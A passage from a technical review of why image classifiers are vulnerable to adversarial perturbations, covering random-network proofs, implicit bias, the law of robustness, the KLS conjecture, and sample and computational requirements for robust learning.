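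1. Apply the same rotation to the channels at every position of x. A random first layer has the same distribution whether or not one rotates its weights, so the fixed input x in a random network behaves like a randomly rotated x in a fixed network.
2. Reversing the sign of the whole input reverses the sign of the score. When c is even, this reversal is itself a rotation, so half of the rotated inputs have a score of at least zero and half have a score of at most zero.
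3. By concentration of measure, almost every rotation is close to both halves.
4. Similar rotations give similar inputs, so almost every rotated input is close to one with the opposite sign. By step 1, the same is true of x in almost every random network.

For any τ, the probability is at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32) that the score at x is zero or that some perturbation with an l2 size of at most

τ|x| / √(c − 2)

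changes its sign. The size can be smaller if the channels vary in many different ways across positions.

The proof is short because it uses only symmetry and a balance between the two signs, without estimating gradients or tracking a signal through the network. If the activations are odd, only the first layer has to be random, and there can be any number of later layers, with any widths and weights. However, the proof gives no method for finding the perturbation.

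Balance is harder to prove for ReLUs because they are not odd functions. Daniely takes several randomly rotated copies of x and shows that the hidden layers keep them well apart. The last random layer then almost certainly gives at least one copy a positive score and at least one a negative score. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, and the number of channels in every layer must be much larger than the logarithm of d.

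The bound depends on the number of channels, c, which limits its use for images. For a probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9. If a fully connected first layer takes the whole image as input, then c = d, and the perturbation is at most 20% of the image's length at d = 3,072 and 2.8% at d = 150,528. An ordinary convolution over a colour photograph has c = 3, which is an odd number and far too small. With c = 4, the guaranteed perturbation could still be several times the image's length. The theorem is more useful for a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, since each patch can count as one position. With patches of 16 by 16 colour pixels, c is 768 and the bound is 39% of the image's length.

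### What carries over to trained networks

Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to length 28, so |x|/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This agrees with the random-weight prediction, but they tested only one value of d, so we can't tell from this whether the distance scales as predicted.

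Some traces of the starting weights survive training, such as the large gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found away from the training images and the unchanged perpendicular weights in Melamed and colleagues' model. But training can also remove the conditions the proofs rely on. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes trained networks that become almost flat around their training points. A nearly flat score has a small gradient, so r can be large. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, robustness rose as the number of linear regions near the data fell.

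Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the image encoders they measured departed strongly from linearity at a change of about one grey level. This suggests that the random-weight argument covers at most very small perturbations of such networks.

### Why training can choose a fragile network

Another line of work analyses the weights that training reaches. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies all N training examples correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles down. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

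minimise |θ|² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ lists all the weights and biases and yᵢ is 1 or −1. The smallest solution satisfies these conditions, although larger ones can too. For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 also put the boundary as far from the data as possible. With a hidden layer, small weights and a distant boundary can be conflicting aims.

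Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training examples of length √d, all at right angles to one another and half in each class. In both networks below, the weight vector of neuron j points towards example j, and every training example gets a score of exactly 1 or −1.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of neuron j | −1 | 0 |
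| Sum of squared first-layer weights and biases | d + 4 | 1 |
| Perturbation that reverses the sign | more than √d/2 | 2.83 |

In the robust network, negative biases keep each neuron inactive unless the input is close to its own example. In the fragile one, every example lies exactly at the threshold for activating all the other neurons. An attacker can move the input slightly towards all the examples of the other class at once. At d = 3,072, each of the 1,536 neurons for that class contributes only 0.0013, but together they lower the score from 1 to −1. The robust network withstands any perturbation of size up to 27.7. Training favours small parameters, and the biases that make the network robust increase the overall size of its parameters.

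The general theorem covers N training examples that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Some network can withstand perturbations of size proportional to √d on these examples. But in every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, a perturbation of order √(d/N) flips the sign of the output on every training example, provided that each class contains a fixed share of the examples. The perturbation has the same direction for every example, up to sign. The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training fits the data.

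For random points on a sphere, the restriction on N allows only about 8 training examples at d = 3,072 and about 40 at d = 150,528. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks outside this range, on random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples with d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still reversed the networks' answers for all the examples closest to the boundary, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the size of the perturbation.

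### Clusters and averaged features

These results concern training examples, but adversarial examples matter most for new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to new inputs and larger training sets by assuming that the data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. The training set needs only about k(ln d)² examples. Under these assumptions, a trained network classifies new points almost perfectly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them. Another network of the same type withstands perturbations of size √d/8.

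The vulnerability cannot come from the data, because a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same examples withstands perturbations of order √d when the clusters are tight. Adding neurons does not remove the vulnerability, because the theorem holds for every width.

But the clusters must be few and well separated. If their centres are at right angles and a typical member is only 1 unit from its centre, the condition allows 9 clusters at d = 3,072 and 309 at d = 150,528. If a typical member is √d from its centre, the condition doesn't allow even two clusters at either size. The guaranteed perturbation shrinks only like 1/√k, so with 9 clusters it is at best about a third of √d, ignoring the theorem's constant.

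*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identified the weights that cause the problem. It proved that, after a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, every neuron that pushes the score towards a class points towards the average of all that class's cluster centres. Suppose the two classes have k/2 clusters each and the score at every centre is 1 or −1. The attacker subtracts a little of every centre in the correct class and adds a little of every centre in the other. Each of the k changes lowers the score by only 1/k, but together they bring it to zero at an l2 distance of √(d/k). For k = 10 and d = 3,072, that distance is 17.5, whereas half the distance between two centres is 39.2. Small contributions add up in the same way in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, but there they come from pixels instead of clusters.

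The proof assumes that the cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other, the starting weights are very small, the output weights are fixed, and the number of coordinates, d, is at least proportional to k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the proof would require at least ten billion coordinates for ten clusters. But in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, the neurons also learnt averages.

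More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that if training uses each example's cluster as its label, the neurons learn separate cluster centres. Adding up the predicted cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. This robustness also depends on gradient descent, which reaches the robust solution here even though other, fragile weights classify the clusters equally well.

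They tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with either two or ten labels. The two-label task was to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and the first five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. They converted the ten-label networks' outputs into two-label answers before comparing the networks. Against projected gradient descent attacks with l2 limits, the networks trained on ten labels were more accurate on both datasets. This supports the prediction about labels, but it doesn't show that averaging was the cause, since ten labels also give a network more information about each image.

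## How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Fitting N training labels takes about N adjustable parameters, much as solving N equations takes N unknowns. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a smooth fit can take about d times as many, where d is the input dimension. The paper measures smoothness by the model's Lipschitz constant L, its steepest slope. The result suggests that adversarial perturbations may persist partly because networks have too few parameters to fit their data smoothly.

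The inputs in their theorem have length about 1, and the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that contain some random noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input, so no model can expect a mean squared error below σ² on new data. A model can still get below it on the training data by memorising the noise. If a model with P parameters reaches a training error of σ² − Δ, then with high probability

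L ≥ (Δ/σ) · √(Nd/P),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. For a fixed amount of noise, keeping L below a constant therefore takes about Nd parameters. With only about N parameters, L is at least of order √d.

A small L guarantees robustness, because if a model gives an example a score of exactly 1 or −1, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can change the sign of the score. This limit is half the length of the input when L = 2, and 1.8% of the length when L = √3,072, or about 55.

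### Why smooth functions rarely fit random labels

The proof uses isoperimetry, which the two-spheres model applied to sets of errors, as a limit on how much a smooth function can vary. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, the data must satisfy

probability that |f(x) − mean| ≥ t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the data. It is 1 for Gaussian inputs of length about 1. The simplest case has labels of 1 or −1 decided by coin tosses, and a model that fits them exactly.

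1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, its values on random inputs mostly lie within about L/√d of their mean.
2. Multiply each value's deviation from the mean by that example's label, and average over the N examples. The labels are random, so the products mostly cancel and the average is typically about L/√(Nd).
3. An exact fit would make this average almost 1. The probability of that is at most about exp(−Nd/(2L²)).
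4. The probability that at least one of M functions fits is at most M times as large. This step is called a union bound.
5. A model with P adjustable parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but if a tiny change in the parameters barely changes the function, a finite grid of parameter settings stands in for all of them. The size of the grid grows like exp(P), up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
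6. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless P is at least about Nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that when a model fits the data only partially, with a training error of σ² − Δ, its outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels by at least Δ/4. The rest of the argument is the same.

With L = 2 and a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (N = 50,000 and d = 3,072), the average in step 2 is typically 0.00016. An exact fit needs an average about 6,200 times as large, which has a probability of about exp(−19 million).

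About Nd parameters are also enough. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are more than 1 apart in high dimensions, unless there are exponentially many of them, so we can put a cone-shaped bump at each training example whose height is the example's label and which falls to zero at distance 0.5. The bumps do not overlap, and the function has L = 2. Storing the function takes d + 1 numbers per example. To use fewer parameters, Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs onto P/N dimensions, which brings the points closer together and makes the bumps steeper. The resulting L is about √(Nd/P), so the law is close to the best possible.

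The setting is also artificial. The constructed function is zero almost everywhere except near the training examples, so it predicts nothing about new inputs. Isoperimetry makes some version of this problem unavoidable. At d = 3,072, any function with L = 2 typically differs from its mean by no more than about 0.04 on new data, so it cannot separate two equally common classes by a wide margin, however many parameters it has. The formal theorem avoids this problem by allowing a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, such as one per class, because a smooth function can take a different value on each. But with the published constants, a mixture of ten requires more than 400,000 training examples, so the theorem does not formally cover CIFAR-10 as ten separate classes.

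### Applying the count to image datasets

For CIFAR-10, Nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million, whereas a plain fit needs about 50,000 parameters. If the images vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, the intrinsic dimension may be a better number to use than d. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law provably holds with the intrinsic dimension for data on certain positively curved surfaces. The table uses Pope and colleagues' estimates from neighbour counts and, for MNIST, also includes estimates from diffusion models.

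| Training set | N | Dimension used | N × dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 66–152 (diffusion models) | 4–9 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7–13 (neighbour counts) | 0.4–0.8 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (all coordinates) | 154 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 13–26 (neighbour counts) | 0.65–1.3 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 150,528 (all coordinates) | 2.1 trillion |
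| ImageNet | 14 million | 26–43 (neighbour counts) | 0.4–0.6 billion |

The effective dimension of the data depends on their spread as well as the number of independent directions. On a sphere of radius r and dimension m, a smooth function with Lipschitz constant L varies by about Lr/√m, so the data behave as if they had m/r² dimensions. A tight cluster with 26 intrinsic dimensions and a radius of 0.5 would behave as if it had 104 dimensions.

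Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to that 3 million than the number of training images, 60,000. But the law is about training error and l2 perturbations, while the experiments measured accuracy on test images under l-infinity perturbations.

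"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumes that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of its number of coordinates. A smooth fit would then require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The paper raises the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist because networks were too small. That conclusion depends on the assumed dimension, since under the neighbour-based estimates in the table, the networks of 2021 were already about large enough.

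The law shows how the required number of parameters grows with N and d, but its constants are too loose to determine whether a particular network is large enough. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, P parameters can represent at most 2^(32P) functions. For Gaussian data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the union bound then shows that an exact fit to random labels with L = 2 takes at least about 870,000 parameters. The bump construction uses 154 million, so even in this idealised case the true requirement is uncertain by a factor of almost 200. The general theorems are looser still. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants, and with these the lower bound on L at CIFAR-10's size exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters.

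### Any bounded data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and proved that L is at least of order Δ√(N/P) for any data in a ball of radius 1. The factor √d disappears because the data might vary mostly in one direction. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by about L across the data instead of L/√d, which makes noise much easier to fit.

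Under this weaker bound, about N parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. As evidence, Wu and colleagues point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a million is 20 times N, so the observation is equally consistent with the original law if the data has an intrinsic dimension of 20.

Their second bound, that L is at least of order ΔN^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters. If enough points fill a ball, some must be close together, and a model that fits the noise has to change quickly between neighbours with different labels. The bound is weak for images. For CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004, and even with 26 dimensions in place of d it is only 1.5.

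Wu and colleagues conclude from this formula that extra dimensions can help by leaving more room between examples, and they suggest adding coordinates to the data. But a weaker lower bound does not mean that trained networks improve. When Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, networks became easier to fool. This was not a direct test of the suggestion, because constant borders do not move the examples apart.

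### Two-layer networks with any weights

The proof of the original law also assumes that the parameters are not too large. A limit is necessary because a single real number can hold unlimited information in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke note that one parameter could select a function from a list that contains an approximation to every smooth function, and they constructed a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates the law. The law still applies to networks with sparse or shared weights. If only s of a network's P weights differ from zero, s replaces P in the formula, up to a logarithmic factor, and a weight that a convolutional network uses in many places counts once.

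Before the general law, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with n neurons that fits noisy labels has L of at least order √(N/n), whatever the size of its weights. Such a network has about d parameters per neuron, so this bound matches √(Nd/P). Wu and colleagues present their first bound as a proof of the conjecture for weights of moderate size, but it divides N by the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons, so it is weaker than the conjectured bound by a factor of √d.

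*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for networks with any piecewise linear activation function, including ReLU. The result assumes that the data are either Gaussian or uniformly distributed on a sphere. Because the weights are arbitrary, no finite grid can cover all the parameter settings, so the proof instead covers the set of functions the networks can compute.

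Each ReLU neuron creates a kink, a sudden change of slope, along one flat surface in the input space. If two neurons have kinks on the same surface, we can merge them. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, because at most points on one surface the other neurons are locally linear. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, no kink can change the slope by more than 2L.

For example, if one neuron has output weight 1,000,000 and a second has output weight −1,000,000 and a kink one-millionth further along, their sum stays between 0 and 1, but its slope between the two kinks is a million. Huge weights therefore either make the function steep or are unnecessary. If they are unnecessary, one can rewrite the network with bounded weights, and the usual union bound then applies.

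Shmalo also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2N neurons that fits N well-separated examples with a constant L, so the number of neurons required is on the order of one per example. For smooth activation functions, which have no kinks, the conjecture remains open except in networks with at most three neurons.

### Log-concave data and the KLS conjecture

Peter relaxed isoperimetry in a different way. The original condition requires the probability of a deviation t to fall like exp(−dt²/(2L²)), as fast as the tail of a bell curve. Peter showed that the same bound on L holds if the probability falls only like exp(−t√d/L), provided P times a logarithmic factor is at most 61N.

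That limit is far below Nd for ordinary images. For larger models, the proved bound on L weakens to about √d · N/P, so keeping L constant requires only about N√d parameters. For CIFAR-10, this is 2.8 million instead of 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Peter constructed data for which the bound does weaken, but only when P exceeds N by a factor of at least hundreds of millions.

This relaxation allows log-concave data. A distribution is log-concave if its density halfway between any two points is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Gaussian distributions are log-concave, and so are uniform distributions over convex shapes. The distribution of photographs almost certainly is not, because the image halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, which is much less likely than either photograph.

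To cover all log-concave data without an extra factor that grows with d, Peter uses the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture of 1995. It concerns the smallest cut that divides a shape into two large parts. A dumbbell can be divided in half by a small cut through its handle, but a convex shape has no such narrow part. The conjecture states that if a convex shape is stretched so that it varies equally in every direction, the smallest flat cut is larger than the smallest cut of any kind by at most a constant factor, which is the same in every dimension.

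If a shape has no small cuts, smooth functions on it can vary only a limited amount. If a function with gentle slopes took low values on one large part of the shape and high values on another, a wide region would have to separate the two parts, and there would be a small cut somewhere in that region. Every function with gentle slopes therefore stays close to its mean, as the law's proof requires.

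Mathematicians had gradually reduced the bound's unwanted growth with dimension, from about √d to ln d and then below. Song and Zhang (2026) proved the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits (KLS) conjecture that October, in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, gave a proof that relies on a criterion of Song and Zhang, and they credit ChatGPT with most of the paper's proofs and ideas. The conjecture arose in work on random walks that sample from convex shapes, and Microsoft Research's *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026) presents the result mainly as an advance in understanding randomised algorithms.

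The proof removes a factor of √(ln d) that an earlier bound had introduced into the law of robustness. This factor is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021) quotes Bubeck as saying of an earlier partial result that, for computer science, "you don't need the full conjecture to get the full impact". The same applies to the law of robustness, because the factor is small next to the law's other constants.

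### Classifiers and robust test error

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 multiplies L by 1,000 but changes none of its answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It assumes that every classifier in a finite set of M makes some errors on new data. If one classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error rate any of them achieves on new data, its inputs' average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order √(ln M/(Nd)). For networks with P 32-bit parameters, ln M is about 22P, so an average distance comparable to the input's length again requires on the order of Nd parameters.

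For a single isoperimetric distribution, such a distance is possible only if the classifier gives nearly every input the same label. The distance to the boundary, counted as negative on one side, is a function with L = 1, so it varies by only about 1/√d. If the classifier uses both labels equally often, inputs are on average about 1/√d from the boundary, however many parameters the classifier has, as in the two-spheres model. The theorem is more relevant to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, and von Berg and colleagues say it extends to them.

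When the parameters can vary continuously, a tiny change can flip every label of a classifier whose scores are close to zero. In this case, von Berg and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average absolute score divided by L. This quantity is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so a small value does not prove that the boundary is close.

They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. The average distance to the boundary, which they estimated with attacks, rose with width and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10 the fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%. The trend is consistent with the law, but the experiments did not test the predicted rate, and wider networks could be more robust for other reasons.

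The law concerns training error, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection with robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem through the robust error, which is the average squared error after the worst perturbation of l2 size up to ε. A perturbation can change the output by at most Lε, so the robust error on training data is at most (√(σ² − Δ) + Lε)². On new data it is at least σ². If the noise level σ² is 0.25, the training error σ² − Δ is 0.09 and Lε is 0.1, the robust error is at most 0.16 on training data and at least 0.25 on new data.

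Fitting the noise therefore creates a gap in robust error when Lε is small. More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order N^(1/d), the same order as in Wu and colleagues' second theorem. If only functions with small robust error are considered, the bound also depends on ε. Neither version involves the number of parameters, so the link between model size and robust accuracy on new data is still missing.

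### More parameters do not ensure robustness

The law gives a necessary condition. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, analysed two simple models to see when it is also sufficient. They defined sensitivity at a new input as the length of the input times the length of the model's gradient there. A robust model's sensitivity should stay bounded as N and d grow.

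In the first model, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. For activation functions such as tanh, whose average slope is not zero, the model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), however many neurons it has. The proof requires noisy labels and N well below d^1.5. The second model is a linear approximation of a two-layer network around its starting weights. If the activation function is symmetric, such as x², the model's sensitivity is at most about √(Nd/P), so Nd parameters are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. This proof covers only training sets with no more than about d examples.

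Simulations with both models showed the same contrast. As the number of parameters grew, sensitivity kept falling with the x² activation but levelled off with tanh, both on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore be robust or fragile. Similarly, widening the ReLU networks that Vardi and colleagues trained had almost no effect on their robustness.

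A large L does not prove that a model is fragile on ordinary inputs either, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit all its training labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. For example, a function made of very narrow spikes at the training examples is extremely steep there and flat almost everywhere else. The law rules out a small L for small models but does not show that a typical test image has an adversarial perturbation.

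The argument also requires label noise. Without it, a smooth rule with few parameters might fit the data perfectly, as a single threshold on the distance from the centre does for the two spheres. The parameter count also depends on the amount of noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If that share of labels of 1 and −1 were flipped at random, σ² would be 0.13, and the parameter count for an exact fit to CIFAR-10 would fall from 154 million to about 20 million.

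The law does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which stopping adversarial training early helped. Whether a model fits the noise matters most for large training sets. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images, for which Nd is about 0.9 trillion, but the law would require roughly that many parameters only if the network had memorised the noise in their labels.

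## Sample requirements and exactly solvable models

Even if a robust classifier exists and the network is large enough to represent it, training may not find it with a limited number of examples and limited time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known method falls short: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples concern the first possibility, but high dimension can also increase the number of examples and the amount of computation needed.

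### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that are both Gaussian clouds. An input x with label y, either 1 or −1, equals yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d. Suppose for simplicity that every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. A learner sees one labelled example (x, y) and uses yx as the weights of a linear classifier.

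1. On a new input from class 1, each coordinate adds 1 to the score on average, so the average score is d.
2. Each coordinate also adds an error, mainly the noise in the weight times the noise in the input, which is typically about σ². These errors mostly cancel, so their sum is only about σ²√d.
3. The score therefore nearly always has the right sign if σ² is a small enough fraction of √d. The noise in each coordinate can grow like d^(1/4), far above the signal of 1, and one example is still enough.
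4. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are mostly noise, so the shift is about 0.8εσd, which exceeds d once ε is above 1.25/σ.
5. Averaging N examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√N. To keep the attacker's shift below d, N must be at least about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

In high dimensions, a classifier can work well on unperturbed inputs even with very inaccurate weights, because weak evidence from d coordinates adds up. The attacker exploits the errors in those weights, which also add up across coordinates. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.25 and σ of about 0.6 × d^(1/4).

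| d | σ | Ordinary error after one example | Robust error after one example | Examples needed for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3.2 | 0.5% | 19% | 3 |
| 3,072 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 41% | 4 |
| 150,528 | 11.9 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 12 |

A classifier that used the exact θ would have a robust error below one in a billion in every row, so the vulnerability comes entirely from having too few examples.

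Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let z be the learner's best estimate of θ after N examples. Given these examples, new inputs from class 1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred on z, and those from the other class follow the same distribution centred on −z. An attacker who subtracts z from inputs in class 1 and adds it to the others centres both distributions on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack is within the limit if no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. A typical coordinate of z is about √(N/(σ² + N)) in size, and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times as big. Robust learning therefore fails if N is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d.

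The same perturbation works on every input in a class and against every learning method, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks. But the logarithm weakens the bound at realistic sizes. With the table's values of ε and σ, the bound rules out learning from a single example only when d is above about a million.

### Binary data, and data without labels

Schmidt and colleagues' second model shows that the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data as well as on d. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches a template for its class with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough to reach 1% ordinary error. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist perturbations comparable in size to τ, and no linear classifier can resist perturbations above 3τ.

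Adding one nonlinear step removes the gap. If the classifier first rounds every positive coordinate to 1 and every negative one to −1, it undoes any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy too. At d = 3,072 and τ = 0.11, a linear classifier whose weights are the true template fails on half of all inputs at ε = 0.22, but with the rounding step it is unaffected until ε reaches 1.

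Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. This suggests that robustness on MNIST is a poor predictor of robustness on photographs.

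On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training set even under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few. Later results support this suspicion. The leading network on RobustBench was trained on far more images, although it also differs in other ways.

The additional examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into two parts, one for ordinary mistakes and one for predictions that change under perturbation. The second part can be measured without labels. They found that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs hardly more labelled examples than ordinary learning. *It Is All About Data*, which reviews 77 papers, also concludes that robust models need more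 examples and that the number rises with dimension, but most of the proofs it covers use simple artificial distributions like the Gaussian model.

### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, separated robustness on training data from robustness on new data. For N well-separated training examples in d dimensions, a ReLU network with Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every point within a fixed distance of each example. Robustness on new data can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

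1. Place points on a grid with K possible values in each of the first d − 1 coordinates, and give each point a label by tossing a coin.
2. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. A flat cut at ½ now classifies every point correctly, and a learner can find a good cut from a number of examples proportional to d.
3. An attacker can erase the tiny difference in the last coordinate. A robust classifier must therefore work out the label from the other coordinates, which means storing the results of K^(d−1) coin tosses.
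4. A network with P parameters can produce only a limited variety of labellings, so P has to grow exponentially with d. This holds even if the network may get a small fixed share of the points wrong.

A robust classifier exists because points with different labels are at least 1/K apart. But a learner would need examples from most of the grid to find it, because each label is an independent coin toss and can't be predicted from neighbouring labels.

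For classes just far enough apart to allow robustness at 8/255, the lower bound at d = 3,072 is about 10⁶¹⁵ parameters, ignoring an unknown constant. This bound applies to the worst possible labelling, and photographs are evidently much easier, given the accuracy that networks of ordinary size reach under attack. When the data lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension m, the bound depends mainly on m. With m = 26 and the same separation, Li and colleagues' formula gives only about 145 parameters, again ignoring the constant, which is too few to be a useful limit for CIFAR-10. They also proved that a network of size roughly exponential in m is sufficient, but only for perturbations that stay on the surface, which excludes the off-surface perturbations to which the codimension account attributes adversarial vulnerability.

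### Few examples but too much computation

If one of M candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can measure each candidate's robust error on the training set and keep the best. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this takes a number of examples proportional to ln M, using the same kind of union bound as in the law of robustness. If θ in the Gaussian model can have any of 2^d sign patterns, about d examples are enough. The result extends to data that neural generators can approximate, where the number of examples grows roughly with the number of weights in the generator. High dimension alone therefore does not make the required number of examples exponential. But the method compares all M candidates, which is computationally infeasible when M is 2^d and d is large.

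To show that no efficient shortcut need exist, they constructed a task with a hidden set of directions. Along each of these directions, both classes follow distributions made of narrow spikes, with the spikes of one class falling between those of the other. Both distributions still share many moments (mean, variance and so on) with a Gaussian, or bell curve. In all other directions, both classes are exactly Gaussian. Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart robustly, but to anyone else the data look almost entirely like Gaussian noise.

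The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data and include logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Bubeck and colleagues then added one more coordinate, equal to 0 in one class and to a small number ρ in the other. This makes ordinary learning easy, because a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy from that coordinate. But an attacker who may change the coordinate by ρ makes it useless, so robust learning remains as hard as before.

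The robust classifier in this task withstands l2 perturbations of only about √(ln d), while a typical input has length √d. At d = 150,528 that is about 1% of the input's length. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, raised the tolerance to a fixed share of the input's length and covered every polynomial-time algorithm. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of the output of a pseudo-random generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. If the seed is half as long as the string, the generator can produce at most 2^(d/2) of the 2^d possible strings. Nearly every random string differs from all of these in more than a tenth of its bits, so the classes are far apart.

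A classifier given the generator's secret key, a pair of large prime numbers, can tell the classes apart quickly. Doing so in polynomial time without the key would break a standard assumption in cryptography. But in principle, a number of examples only proportional to the key's length would be enough to identify it.

These results concern the difficulty of finding a robust classifier rather than verifying a given network. Both learning tasks are constructed to hide the robust feature, and Bubeck and colleagues called a similar proof for natural data the most important open question. The results show that computational difficulty can prevent robust learning, but give no evidence that it does so for photographs.

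### Exact errors when N grows with d

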